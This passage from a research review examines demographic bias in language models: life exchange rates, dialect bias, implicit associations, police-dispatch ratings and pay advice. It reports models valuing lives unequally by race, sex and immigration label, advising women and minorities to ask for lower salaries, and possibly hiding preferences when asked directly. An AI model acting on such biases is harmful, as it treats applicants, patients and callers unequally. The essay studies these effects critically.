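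The differences by sex were smaller. According to the blogger, every model favored saving women over men, and most ranked non-binary people above both. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two thirds of a woman's. GPT-5 Mini had the largest reported ratio, valuing one woman as much as 4.35 men.

Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only model that valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex. The blogger thought that xAI had done this on purpose, because equality is close to Musk's stated views, and doubted that the other companies had intended their models' rates. Nobody outside xAI knows whether it was deliberate. A training change that made the model less sensitive to how a prompt describes people could have had the same effect without anyone targeting race or sex. Either way, Grok shows that a capable model trained on large amounts of internet text need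 not produce unequal rates.

GPT-5's pattern on race is hard to explain as a response to need. If the model were estimating which groups are worse off, it should distinguish between the non-White groups, whose incomes and life expectancies differ a good deal. Instead it treats those groups alike and only White people differently. This looks more like a learned response to the category "White" than a judgement about people's circumstances.

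The direction agrees with the hiring audits, in which most newer models with a racial gap favour Black candidates and nearly all with a gap by sex favour women. The sizes can't be compared directly, because a hiring gap is a difference between two acceptance rates, while an exchange rate is a ratio that depends on the slope. In the invented model with the flat slope, an eightfold exchange rate would mean choosing the favoured person about 58 percent of the time when the numbers were equal. With the steep slope, it would mean 98 percent. Working out how often a model would choose a Black patient over a White one therefore requires the choice frequencies as well as the ratio.

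Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models. In 2026, Zhou and Ackerman fitted scales that reproduced some of the unequal values for nationalities, so the original results are less likely to be peculiar to GPT-4o.

### One group under two names

The blogger's immigration categories included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for largely the same people. If the rates measured how much a model values those people, they should have been about equal for the two names.

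Claude Haiku 4.5 valued people described as "undocumented immigrants" far more than people described as "illegal aliens". It ranked undocumented immigrants above every other category, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans and about 7,000 times that of agents of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. It ranked illegal aliens below native-born Americans and second from the bottom, above only ICE agents, although it would still save one illegal alien over 100 ICE agents. These figures imply that it valued undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as much as illegal aliens, but no more than about 70 times as much.

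In GPT-5, the gap was smaller but still large. The model valued all kinds of immigrants about equally, except for illegal aliens. It valued legal immigrants 33 times as much as ICE agents, and illegal aliens about three times as much as ICE agents, so the label "illegal aliens" lowered the value it gave the same people by roughly nine tenths.

A reader of the blog post suggested that the models were reacting to the tone of each description. People who write "undocumented immigrants" are usually sympathetic to them, while people who write "illegal aliens" usually want stricter enforcement, so a model trained on such writing would learn to continue each phrase differently. The reader proposed testing this with other descriptions. If tone matters most, the models should value "mother" and "father" more equally than "women" and "men", value people with brown eyes about as much as people with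 blue eyes, and value "an American with German ancestry" much more than "White".

A defender of the value account could reply that people are also sensitive to wording. Pollsters get different answers when they rename a tax or a welfare programme, and nobody infers that the respondents have no political values. But if a change of name can produce a factor of 40 or more, which is as large as any racial gap in these results, then a similar gap between "White" and "Black" might also come from the words. However, hiring audits that signal race through first names or colleges, and never use the word "White", find a lean in the same direction. Tone alone is therefore unlikely to explain which groups the models favour, but it could explain much of the size of the exchange rates.

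The character account would also predict the effect of the two names, at least in part. If a phrase suggests what kind of person is speaking, the model may answer as that kind of person would expect. The opinion of immigrants it expresses would then depend on the kind of speaker the phrase suggests. Researchers could test this by keeping the phrase and changing the speaker, for example by having an immigrants' rights lawyer quote the words "illegal aliens" from a statute.

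### The worth of a life or the worth of the news

The reader who reran part of the study suspected that here too the models were comparing two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save. The original wording includes no statement that choosing one group means letting the other die.

The reader therefore added the other group's fate to each option. GPT-4o's choice between 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims saved became a choice between 600 Christians saved while 500 Muslims die, and 500 Muslims saved while 600 Christians die. If the original wording already implied that the other group would die, the exchange rates should have stayed about the same.

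| GPT-4o's estimated exchange rates | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

All four ratios moved towards 1, and the reader wasn't sure that the ratio of 1.4 could be distinguished from 1, given the noise. The gap between Nigeria and the United States fell from about twelvefold to twofold. The order of the groups did not change. The reader concluded that the scale might rank some groups consistently across wordings, but that the sizes of the differences varied, which is evidence against a single utility function that the model applies everywhere.

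The new wording may have made GPT-4o less partial between groups. But it also put both numbers into both options, which could have made the model's choices depend more on how many people would die. That would steepen the slope and lower the ratio even if the preference between groups stayed just as strong. Distinguishing these effects would require comparing the slopes and constants under the two wordings.

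The study's first author defended the original design. He said his team had deliberately asked about states of the world, each compared with whatever baseline the model assumes, and had not meant the options to exclude each other. He would not expect an explicit choice between two groups to give the same utilities, because it describes different states of the world. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this and that models don't have a single utility function, but he did not accept that the utilities were therefore meaningless.

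This defence led the reader to a deeper objection. If the options are pieces of news, their utilities include everything the news implies, so the results can't be described as the value of a life. In the reader's example, you hear that someone in Nigeria has been saved from dying of malaria. Malaria is common there, so the illness is no surprise and the rescue is good news. The same news about someone in the United States, where malaria is rare, might mean that an outbreak has begun. You could value the two people equally and still prefer the Nigerian news. A scale fitted to your answers would then give Nigerian lives a higher exchange rate, which could be reported as evidence that you value Americans less.

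The first author answered that the real prompts said "terminal illness", and that people in every country die of terminal illnesses, so learning that a thousand people in some country have one tells you nothing new about the world. He thought it fair to describe the results as valuing lives from one country above those from another, if this means a departure from a baseline, though he accepted that others might disagree.

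He seems to be right about malaria itself. The example works because malaria is much rarer in one country than in the other, which isn't true of cancer or heart disease. The reader replied that malaria was only an extreme illustration of a general problem. That is fair, but a general problem can be very small in a particular case, and explaining a tenfold ratio would take a large difference in what the two pieces of news imply.

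Differences in medical care could still affect the ranking by country, because a patient in a rich country might have recovered anyway, so a rescue there might achieve less. The first author's team had already tested a version that described the patients as people "who would otherwise die". He reported that the sizes of the utilities were quite robust to the change, which counts against medical care as the main explanation for the ranking.

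He also said that the prompts in this experiment included the phrase, and argued that it makes it fairly clear that the options exclude each other. The reader then asked which version of the prompt had produced the published chart. The released code contains both, but the notebook that draws the chart loads the results of the version without the phrase, and its plot is identical to the published one. If the published chart did come from that version, an argument based on the phrase doesn't apply to it, although the reported robustness suggests that the chart would look similar either way.

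The reader's other, harder question was why spelling out that the choice was exclusive shrank the ratios so much if the prompt had already made it exclusive. By then the reader felt that the author kept correcting mistakes the reader had not made, and the author said that the conversation had become adversarial and that he was only trying to explain the work. His reply addressed neither question.

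The final version of the paper addresses part of the dispute in its limitations section. Mazeika and colleagues say that each outcome describes the world relative to an unstated baseline, which may differ between models. If a model's baseline already included a cure for cancer, the model would assign little value to the outcome that cancer has been cured. They treat this mainly as a problem for comparing models, and report little distortion in practice. The paper still describes the exchange rates as biases in how GPT-4o values lives.

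That description needs evidence from cases where the prompt makes clear that the model's choice decides who lives. The reader's version comes closer to this than the original, and GPT-4o shows much weaker preferences between nationalities in it. The groups rank in the same order in both versions, which suggests that some preference remains, although the table compares only three groups in each category and a few of its ratios are close to 1.

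The high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found between different wordings don't settle whether wording changes the size of the gaps between groups. The correlation could be 1 even if every gap under one wording were a third of its size under another. They also changed the phrasing less than the reader did, for example by asking which option the model would "select" instead of which it prefers.

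### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing GPT-4o to take a side. They presented every possible pair of the same eleven countries in both orders. One version used a four-point scale on which every answer favoured one side, and the other added a middle answer, "No preference". They repeated the questions three times at the same level of randomness as the original study and averaged the ratings for each country.

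GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, as in the original study, but on the five-point scale it answered "No preference" for every pair, so all eleven countries scored the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that the exchange rates may reflect the test's design more than any bias in the model, and that answers like these are largely constructed in response to how a question is asked. They note that they averaged ratings instead of fitting logarithmic curves, so they reproduced the general finding of unequal values but not the rates themselves.

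A perfectly uniform result is unlikely to occur by accident, which suggests that GPT-4o applied a rule, presumably that one should not rank human lives by nationality. Developers train models to follow such rules, and this rule may be GPT-4o's whole considered view. But a model that has a preference and has learned to avoid expressing it when possible would produce the same result. Mazeika and colleagues had already said that GPT-4o might deny its preferences when asked directly, and offering a "No preference" option is close to asking directly.

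A doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets a ventilator might favour one nationality more often than chance, perhaps without noticing, even if she would sincerely deny that preference in a survey. Her choice is what matters to the patients. Forced choices are therefore a reasonable test of what a model does when it has to choose, but a poor test of whether it thinks the choice ought to go that way.

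The neutral answers are also evidence of how strong the preference is. A model that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, and had no rule against saying so, would have no reason to say it was indifferent. The preference is either weak enough for the model to ignore when it can, or overridden by a rule. In either case, the exchange rate would not predict the model's answers once a neutral option is available.

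Khan and colleagues also tested how much the form of a question matters. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the answers could therefore change whether a model's responses look closer to those of people in Japan or Brazil.

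They also tested preferences that the models had to apply to a task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in six pairs of contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models then judged 600 pairs of letters. The table shows how many of the six contrasts gave significantly different results when the researchers changed one feature of the test.

| Change to the test | Contrasts affected, out of 6 |
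|---|---|
| Comparing two letters instead of rating each separately | 3 |
| Using a rating scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 |
| Playing a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 |

The published effect sizes are harder to interpret than these counts. For changes with two versions, the researchers multiply each version's average by its share of the sample before subtracting one from the other. If the versions have different numbers of answers, the result can be well above zero even when the averages are equal. This may be why one contrast's effect for reasoning is fairly large (0.298) but not statistically significant.

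Some of the changes should affect a sensible judge. A career coach and a hiring manager may want different things from a letter, and people rate two candidates differently when they see them side by side. The effect of the rating scale is more troubling, since the number of points on it has nothing to do with the letters. Khan and colleagues say that their experiments are limited and that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances. Their results make it unsafe to infer a preference from one format, but they don't show that every preference disappears when the format changes. The hiring leans towards women and Black candidates have persisted through many such changes.

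### Quick answers and considered ones

For all the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues published, the models had to answer with a single letter. During the dispute, the study's first author said his team had tried letting models reason before answering, which brought the rates "much closer to 1". He said they would soon add these results to the paper, but the final version does not contain them. No figures show how close the rates came, in which models, or for which groups.

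He suggested that the two kinds of answer could be seen as expressing different values. Psychologists often distinguish quick, intuitive judgements (System 1) from slow, deliberate ones (System 2). On this reading, the single letter expresses a model's intuitive values and the reasoned answer expresses its considered ones. A model's evaluation of an outcome would then depend on how much computation it can use to reason about it.

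A reader of the October 2025 post took the remark to mean that the effect disappears entirely in models that reason. This goes further than the evidence, since "much closer to 1" could describe a ratio that falls from ten to two. The reader also argued that any future system trusted with life-and-death decisions would reason first. Someone else replied that hospitals and armies might prefer quick models because such decisions are urgent, and would pass difficult cases to people anyway. The first reader thought this unlikely, since reasoning models are already cheap and do better on almost every test. If that is right, answers given without reasoning matter less, though companies still use models this way to sort large numbers of applications or messages.

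A single rule of treating people equally could also explain the change, without two sets of values. Reasoning gives a model the chance to identify the question as a ranking of people by nationality and then apply the rule. Much the same rule seems to have produced "No preference" in every one of GPT-4o's answers to Khan and colleagues. It might well count as a value, but it would apply only where the model detects that equal treatment is at issue, which is obvious when one sentence compares two nationalities.

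Reasoning could also affect the slope. A model that writes "600 people is more than 500" before it answers will probably give more weight to the numbers. That would make the slope steeper and bring the exchange rate closer to 1, even if the model's lean toward one group is unchanged. If reasoning only made the answers more consistent, however, the slope and the difference between the constants would grow by the same factor, and the exchange rate would stay the same.

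These explanations predict different results. If the model is applying a rule, it should mention equality in its reasoning, and its choices between one person from each country should move towards an even split. If it is paying more attention to numbers, those choices should stay as lopsided as before, but it should become much more likely to save the larger group when the numbers differ. Researchers could test the predictions about choices with the data they already need for the exchange rates, by publishing the slopes and constants along with the ratios.

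Hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks give some reason to doubt that reasoning replaces one set of values with another. The gap that reasoning had removed came back when the models had to be more selective. Race was only implied, by a name or a college, and never appeared in their written reasoning. A model might therefore treat lives equally when a question names the groups but still favour one when the groups are only implied. One could test this by giving a model that reasons a list of patients with names, ages and medical notes, asking it to assign a single bed, and changing only the names.

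## Whether the bias is consistent across tasks, cues and languages

If a model has a general preference for a group, as the value account holds, it should favour that group in every task, whatever the prompt's language and whatever cue identifies the group's members. Few researchers have tested one model on many tasks, so most of the evidence comes from comparing studies of different models. The dialect studies are an exception, because they include two models that Gao and colleagues also audited for hiring.

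### Dialect as a sign of race

More than 30 million people speak African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he works habitually. Like a first name, text in the dialect suggests the writer's race without stating it.

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise test, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for twelve versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They took about 2,000 tweets in the dialect and paired each with a translation, so that "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable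 the model found various adjectives as the next word. For paired texts, the association of an adjective with the dialect is

q = average of log [ P(adjective | dialect text) / P(adjective | standard text) ]

which is positive if the adjective is more probable after the dialect version.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' stereotypes about ethnic groups. Those the models most associated with the dialect, such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", were less favourable on average than the adjectives people chose for African Americans in any of the studies. When the prompt named the race instead, the top adjectives for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable.

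The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the statement was in the dialect and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for dialect speakers and 22.8 percent for standard English speakers.

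Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback hides racism without removing it. They compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the top adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the race. When the prompt used the dialect instead, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. They suggest that developers know about overt racism and train against it, while the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects.

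GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could differ in other ways too, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the training themselves. They applied three common methods of training on human preferences to Llama 3 8B, and one of the three to another small model, Mistral 7B. The associations with the dialect followed much the same pattern after each method. After one method, Llama's scores for personality traits on the paired texts rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Nearly every trait's score rose by about the same amount, so the differences between traits barely changed.

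However, Llama 3 associated the dialect with both very good and very bad traits, and standard English with neutral ones, so those differences were not simply unfavorable to the dialect. The training data were also about helpfulness and harmlessness in general, and Barnhart and colleagues had the resources to adjust only a small part of each model. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary preference training doesn't remove dialect bias as a side effect, but leaves open whether training aimed at the bias would.

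Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested training aimed directly at dialect bias in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They first had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate paired dialect and standard versions of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models rated the standard version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions together, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then trained Llama to give the two versions equal scores. This reduced the gap for about half the traits when Llama rated the tweets separately, but the gap grew for eight of the twelve when it rated them side by side, so the correction didn't carry over reliably from one format to the other.

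Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race and gave the model nothing the person had written, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of a tweet that the model still had to rate. A model could describe Black people favorably in general and still give the tweet a lower rating.

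### Race or standard English?

The models might be judging prose style more than the writer's character. In Kondapally and colleagues' separate ratings, the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which are close to judgements about style. The gap for determination, which has little to do with style, was negligible. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a preference that need not involve the writer's character. Given the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The models also often changed their label for a tweet (positive, negative or neutral) when it was translated. Gemma-3 27B did this in 13 percent of the pairs where rewording the tweet within the dialect had not changed the label.

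Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could fully account for their results. At least in the older models they tested, there seems to be a racial stereotype as well as a general bias toward standard prose.

In hiring, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest lean towards Black names of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues audited, and GPT-4o-mini also favoured them. But both models rate a tweet lower when it is in a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans. Neither a general preference for Black people nor a general prejudice against them would produce this combination.

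A defender of the value account could reply that the models have two preferences, one for Black applicants and one for standard English, and that each test detects only one of them. That may be right, but then the models don't have a single attitude toward a group. It also means that a name audit can't predict how a real applicant will fare, because real applicants write their own cover letters. Researchers could test this by putting a Black or White name above a letter in either dialect and checking whether the Black name still has an advantage.

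### Word associations in models that pass explicit tests

GPT-4 looks almost unbiased on standard tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, 98 percent of the time it correctly replied that it couldn't tell. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and seven other models less directly, by adapting the Implicit Association Test. That test compares how quickly people sort words when, for example, female names share a response key with words about home and when they share one with words about work.

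Instead of timing the models, they gave them a shuffled list of words from two categories and asked them to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

score = s₁ + s₂ − 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of words in each category that got the stereotyped label. In one example, GPT-4 labelled five of seven humanities words "girl" and five of seven science words "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 gave "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1. Taking the eight models together, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

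The perfect score probably exaggerates the bias. A model may sort the eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words into two sets and then choose only once which label goes with which set, so a slight preference would be enough to produce a score of 1. "Black" and "white" also have old associations, as colours, with bad and good, and the bias was smaller when names of African origin replaced them.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make related decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for a job as an executive and the other for a job as a secretary. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. It also tended to choose the wife in a young couple to lead a workshop on weddings and the husband to lead one on management. These decisions were less biased than the word associations, and in one case the models favoured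 the marginalised group, gay candidates.

This task differs from the hiring audits, although the result looks like the reverse of theirs. In an audit, the model decides whether a person should get an interview. Here both people get something, and the model decides who suits what. A model could be inclined to give women more chances and still assume that they would rather talk about weddings.

Reasoning weakens the associations in some models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated fifteen of the tests with newer models. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when it could reason first. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which answers directly. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

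Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. "Cause", for example, is neutral in itself but usually appears near bad things, such as damage or illness. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, it lets some models recognise a stereotype and apply a rule against it, much as it may have done for the exchange rates between lives.

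### Playing people and advising them

Some studies of "implicit bias" examine how models portray groups rather than how they treat them. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 characters for each of several groups and then act as each character in a situation such as a flood warning. The characters' behavior differed significantly by group in eleven of twelve combinations of a situation with sex, race or politics. GPT-4o showed a significant bias in only one combination when asked which group someone who made a given choice probably belonged to.

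Of the 100 Asian characters, 99 obeyed official advice not to join a protest, while none of the Black or Native American characters did. Of 200 conservatives, 198 chose to train as plumbers instead of astronauts.

A novelist could write these stereotyped characters without preferring any of the groups. GPT-4o was predicting how people behave, and its predictions were in the right direction in all six cases where Li and colleagues found solid evidence about real people. The set-up also encouraged caricature. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o one social fact about each character and had it write a description that included how the person would probably act in the situation. When they left out these tailored descriptions, the differences by sex and race in the flood scenario disappeared. The experiment is good evidence of exaggerated beliefs about groups, and a reason for caution when using models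 to simulate a population, but it has little bearing on whom a model would favour.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gave the same four models three tasks, which tested portrayal, judgement and advice. In the portrayal task, each model answered exam questions while playing a person of a certain sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than chance might produce, so the models didn't play any group as less knowledgeable.

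In the judgement task, users stated their sex, gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the difference between the sexes was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. In the advice task, users asked what salary to request in a job interview in Denver. The models often suggested substantially less to women than to men, and less to Black and Hispanic users. Sorokovikova and colleagues compared 400 pairs of groups and found significant differences in 111, whereas about 20 would be expected by chance.

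The same models were therefore more generous to women when marking and less generous when advising them on pay. The marking resembles the lean towards women in hiring, while the advice resembles the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected. Here too, the models may be predicting what employers pay, but that is a poor reason to advise women to ask for less. An adviser who wanted women to do well would suggest at least the same figure as for men, unless the adviser expected employers to punish women for asking. If these models do prefer women, that preference doesn't extend to pay advice.

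### Which police calls are urgent

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models read transcripts of emergency calls and rated their urgency on a five-level scale that American dispatchers use, from a report that needs no officer (1) to an exceptional danger (5). The study used fifteen pairs of calls, each in English and Mandarin. In some pairs, one transcript identified a person as Muslim or a suspect as a Black man, and the other gave no such description. In the rest, a person was male in one transcript and female in the other. The study measured bias as the difference in average rating between the two versions.

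For six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the average size of the difference was 0.015 levels. For the other nine, where the right rating was less clear, it was 0.207. This fits the pattern in hiring, where a name matters most when the decision is close. The differences were largest for religion (0.193 levels on average), followed by sex (0.117) and race (0.082).

For religion and race, the direction of the bias changed from call to call. Describing a man as Muslim raised the urgency rating by 0.39 levels in English when he had left a bag in a subway station and hurried off, but lowered it by 0.23 levels when he was loitering near a monument. Most of that decrease came from a few models, especially Claude, which lowered its rating by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. Models rated a call about a drunk man harassing people outside a bar as slightly more urgent if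 he was Black, but rated a call about a man who had followed the caller home as less urgent if he was Black.

The models may be judging the caller as well as the suspect, since neither a liking for a group nor a prejudice against it would reverse like this. If a caller reports a man just for standing near a monument and mentions his turban, a model might suspect that the turban alarmed the caller. An abandoned bag is suspicious in itself, so the same detail could make that call seem more serious. This wouldn't easily explain the call about being followed, where the caller describes a real threat. It also can't be checked against the models' reasons, because Guey and colleagues collected one-word ratings.

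The results for sex are more consistent. When the person being followed was a woman, the call got a higher rating in both languages, and no model rated it lower. This could reflect a preference for protecting women or a belief that they are in more danger. When the suspect was a woman, there was no consistent pattern.

The average size of the bias also varied widely between models, from 0.27 levels in DeepSeek and 0.22 in Claude to 0.03 in Llama 4 Maverick. Claude's bias was mostly about religion. Guey and colleagues ran each transcript thirty times, but they set the models' randomness to zero and used only ten different ways of opening and closing the call. Many of the runs were therefore nearly identical, so the results are less certain than they would be with thirty independent answers. The study also used only one script for each type of situation, which is another reason for some caution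 about the exact figures.

### Different languages

Overall bias in the police study was almost the same in English and Mandarin, but the languages differed on sex and race in ways that cancelled out in the average. Bias about sex was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154 levels against 0.079), and bias about race was about twice as large in English (0.109 against 0.055). A model's bias on a call in English was also a poor guide to its bias on the same call in Mandarin. Guey and colleagues found a correlation between the two of 0.56 for religion, 0.45 for race and 0.30 for sex.

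The opinions that models express vary less between languages. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek fifteen questions based on an international survey of values, in six languages. In all six, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, though many speakers of those languages would agree. The differences she found between languages were modest. DeepSeek encouraged a user to attend a protest when the question was in English, but tried to talk the user out of it in Chinese. When asked which quality is most important for children to learn, GPT-4o chose tolerance in English and good manners in Chinese, but DeepSeek chose tolerance even in Chinese, so the difference may be random.

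Piper also noticed Claude reasoning in English before it answered in another language. If other models do the same, their agreement across languages is less surprising, because they reason in English whatever language they answer in. This is less likely when a model rates a police call in one word, at least if it doesn't reason first. Developers may also find it easier to make a model's opinions uniform than its judgements, since an opinion about equality is an obvious thing to train.

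Some biases persist across languages. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly but usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", regardless of language. The advantage for women in hiring also appeared when Hoffstedde and colleagues wrote everything in Japanese.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

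*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether we can learn a model's values by asking it, as the uniformity of its stated opinions might suggest. Twelve instruction-tuned models answered standard questionnaires about personality and self-control, then completed behavioural tasks that included the word-association test for social bias. In people, greater self-control goes with less stereotyping.

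Post-training made the models' descriptions of themselves more consistent, but those descriptions did little to predict their behaviour. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50 percent. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction. Telling a model that it was an agreeable character made it describe itself as much more agreeable, but had little effect on how readily it gave in to a user's opinion.

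Han and colleagues' test may be too harsh, because it looked for links between self-description and behaviour within each model, across repeated runs with slightly different prompts and settings. If post-training has made a model describe itself almost identically every time, there is hardly any variation to correlate with its behaviour. A man who is always punctual and always calls himself punctual would show no correlation either. The result for invented characters doesn't have this problem, because the descriptions changed a great deal and the behaviour didn't change accordingly. The study also left out reasoning models.

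A model's statement that it treats everyone equally is weak evidence that it does. This also limits the character account, because if post-training produced a fully coherent character, its description of itself should match its behavior at least as well as a person's does.

### The same argument about people

Psychologists have argued for decades about what the Implicit Association Test measures. The traditional view, as Apsel and Jones describe it, is that the test detects personal attitudes that people can't or won't express. Its scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. A newer view is that the scores mostly reflect which things people have repeatedly encountered together, regardless of what they believe. Simple computer models that learn only which words occur near each other show similar associations, which supports the newer view.

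A person's score on a bias test often changes from one sitting to the next, while the averages of large groups, such as the residents of a region, are much steadier. Some psychologists conclude that the bias is mainly a property of situations, which change from moment to moment for one person but stay much the same for a whole town. Others reply that people may have stable biases that the test measures badly. The test's errors would then cancel out in a large average, producing the same pattern.

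Some invented numbers show why the reply works. Suppose that people's true biases have a variance of 1, of which 0.05 comes from differences between towns, and that each test adds random error with a variance of 1. The correlation between one person's scores on two occasions is then

1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

If researchers test 1,000 new people in each town every year, the correlation between a town's averages in two years is

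0.05 / (0.05 + 1.95/1,000) = 0.96

In this example, no one's bias depends on the situation, yet individuals look erratic and towns look steady. We therefore can't use this pattern to decide between the two views.

Language models, like people, learn associations from things that occur together. A model's associations may be closer to a town's average score than to one resident's, because its training text comes from millions of writers.

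The reply about noisy measurement is much weaker for models. A researcher can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, which nobody can do with a person, and average out the randomness. If the bias still differs between two prompts, the prompts are responsible. This makes the situational view more plausible for models than for people. The bias can still be harmful, because an employer may use the same prompt for a million applications, which keeps the situation constant.

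The word-association test for people also differs from the version for models because it measures reaction times, which people find hard to control. A model that writes "black" after "horrible" has the whole pairing in its context. Its test is closer to an odd questionnaire than to a measure of reflexes, which may be why some models stop giving stereotyped answers when they reason before answering.

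### Which biases travel

The table sets out who comes out ahead in several tasks.

| Task | What reveals the group | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview | First name | Women and, in most newer models, Black applicants |
| Checking an exam answer | The user's statement | Women |
| Rating a call from someone being followed | The transcript | Women |
| Suggesting a salary to ask for | The user's statement | Men |
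| Deciding who gets which role | Names | Men and White candidates, for the senior role |
| Rating a tweet | Dialect | Writers of standard English |

Of the biases that could count as a preference for a group, the bias in favour of women appears in the widest range of settings. It appears whether gender is indicated by a name or stated explicitly, in English, Japanese and Mandarin, and in tasks as different as hiring and police dispatch. In all these tasks, the model decides whether to give somebody a chance, credit or help. The bias disappears, and often reverses, when the model estimates what a woman will be paid or guesses which role suits her. If it is a value, it is something like giving women the benefit of the doubt, and it coexists with ordinary stereotypes about them.

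The bias in favour of Black applicants is less consistent. It remains when colleges rather than names indicate race, but it reverses in at least two of the models that have it when dialect is the cue. A caller's description of a suspect as Black can raise or lower a rating. Bias about Muslims in the police calls has no stable direction even within one task.

The preference for standard English appears in almost every task researchers have tested: rating character, choosing jobs for people, reaching verdicts and continuing sentences. It is the most consistent bias in this group of studies. It may be a preference about language rather than people, but an applicant who loses a job because of it is harmed either way.

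## Fine-tuning experiments on how narrow training changes character

Audits of finished models can show which biases occur together, but not whether acquiring one habit leads to others. Researchers test this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. If they teach the model one new habit and the rest of its behaviour changes too, something in the model must connect them. On the character account, they are connected because the same kind of person would show both.

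### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as a clue to who the Assistant is. A base model can write as many kinds of people. When developers train it to give a certain answer, the people who would give that answer become more likely and the others less likely. In the strictest version of this idea, training works like Bayes' rule. For two characters A and B, and an answer y to a request x,

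new odds of A over B = old odds × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B)

Suppose a malicious programmer would put a security hole in code half the time, and a conscientious one would do so by mistake 1 percent of the time. Training on one insecure answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer over the conscientious one by 50. If the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, both programmers would write it almost every time, so the answer would be little evidence of either character and would barely change the odds. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children, where praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praise for playing a bully in the school play teaches acting.

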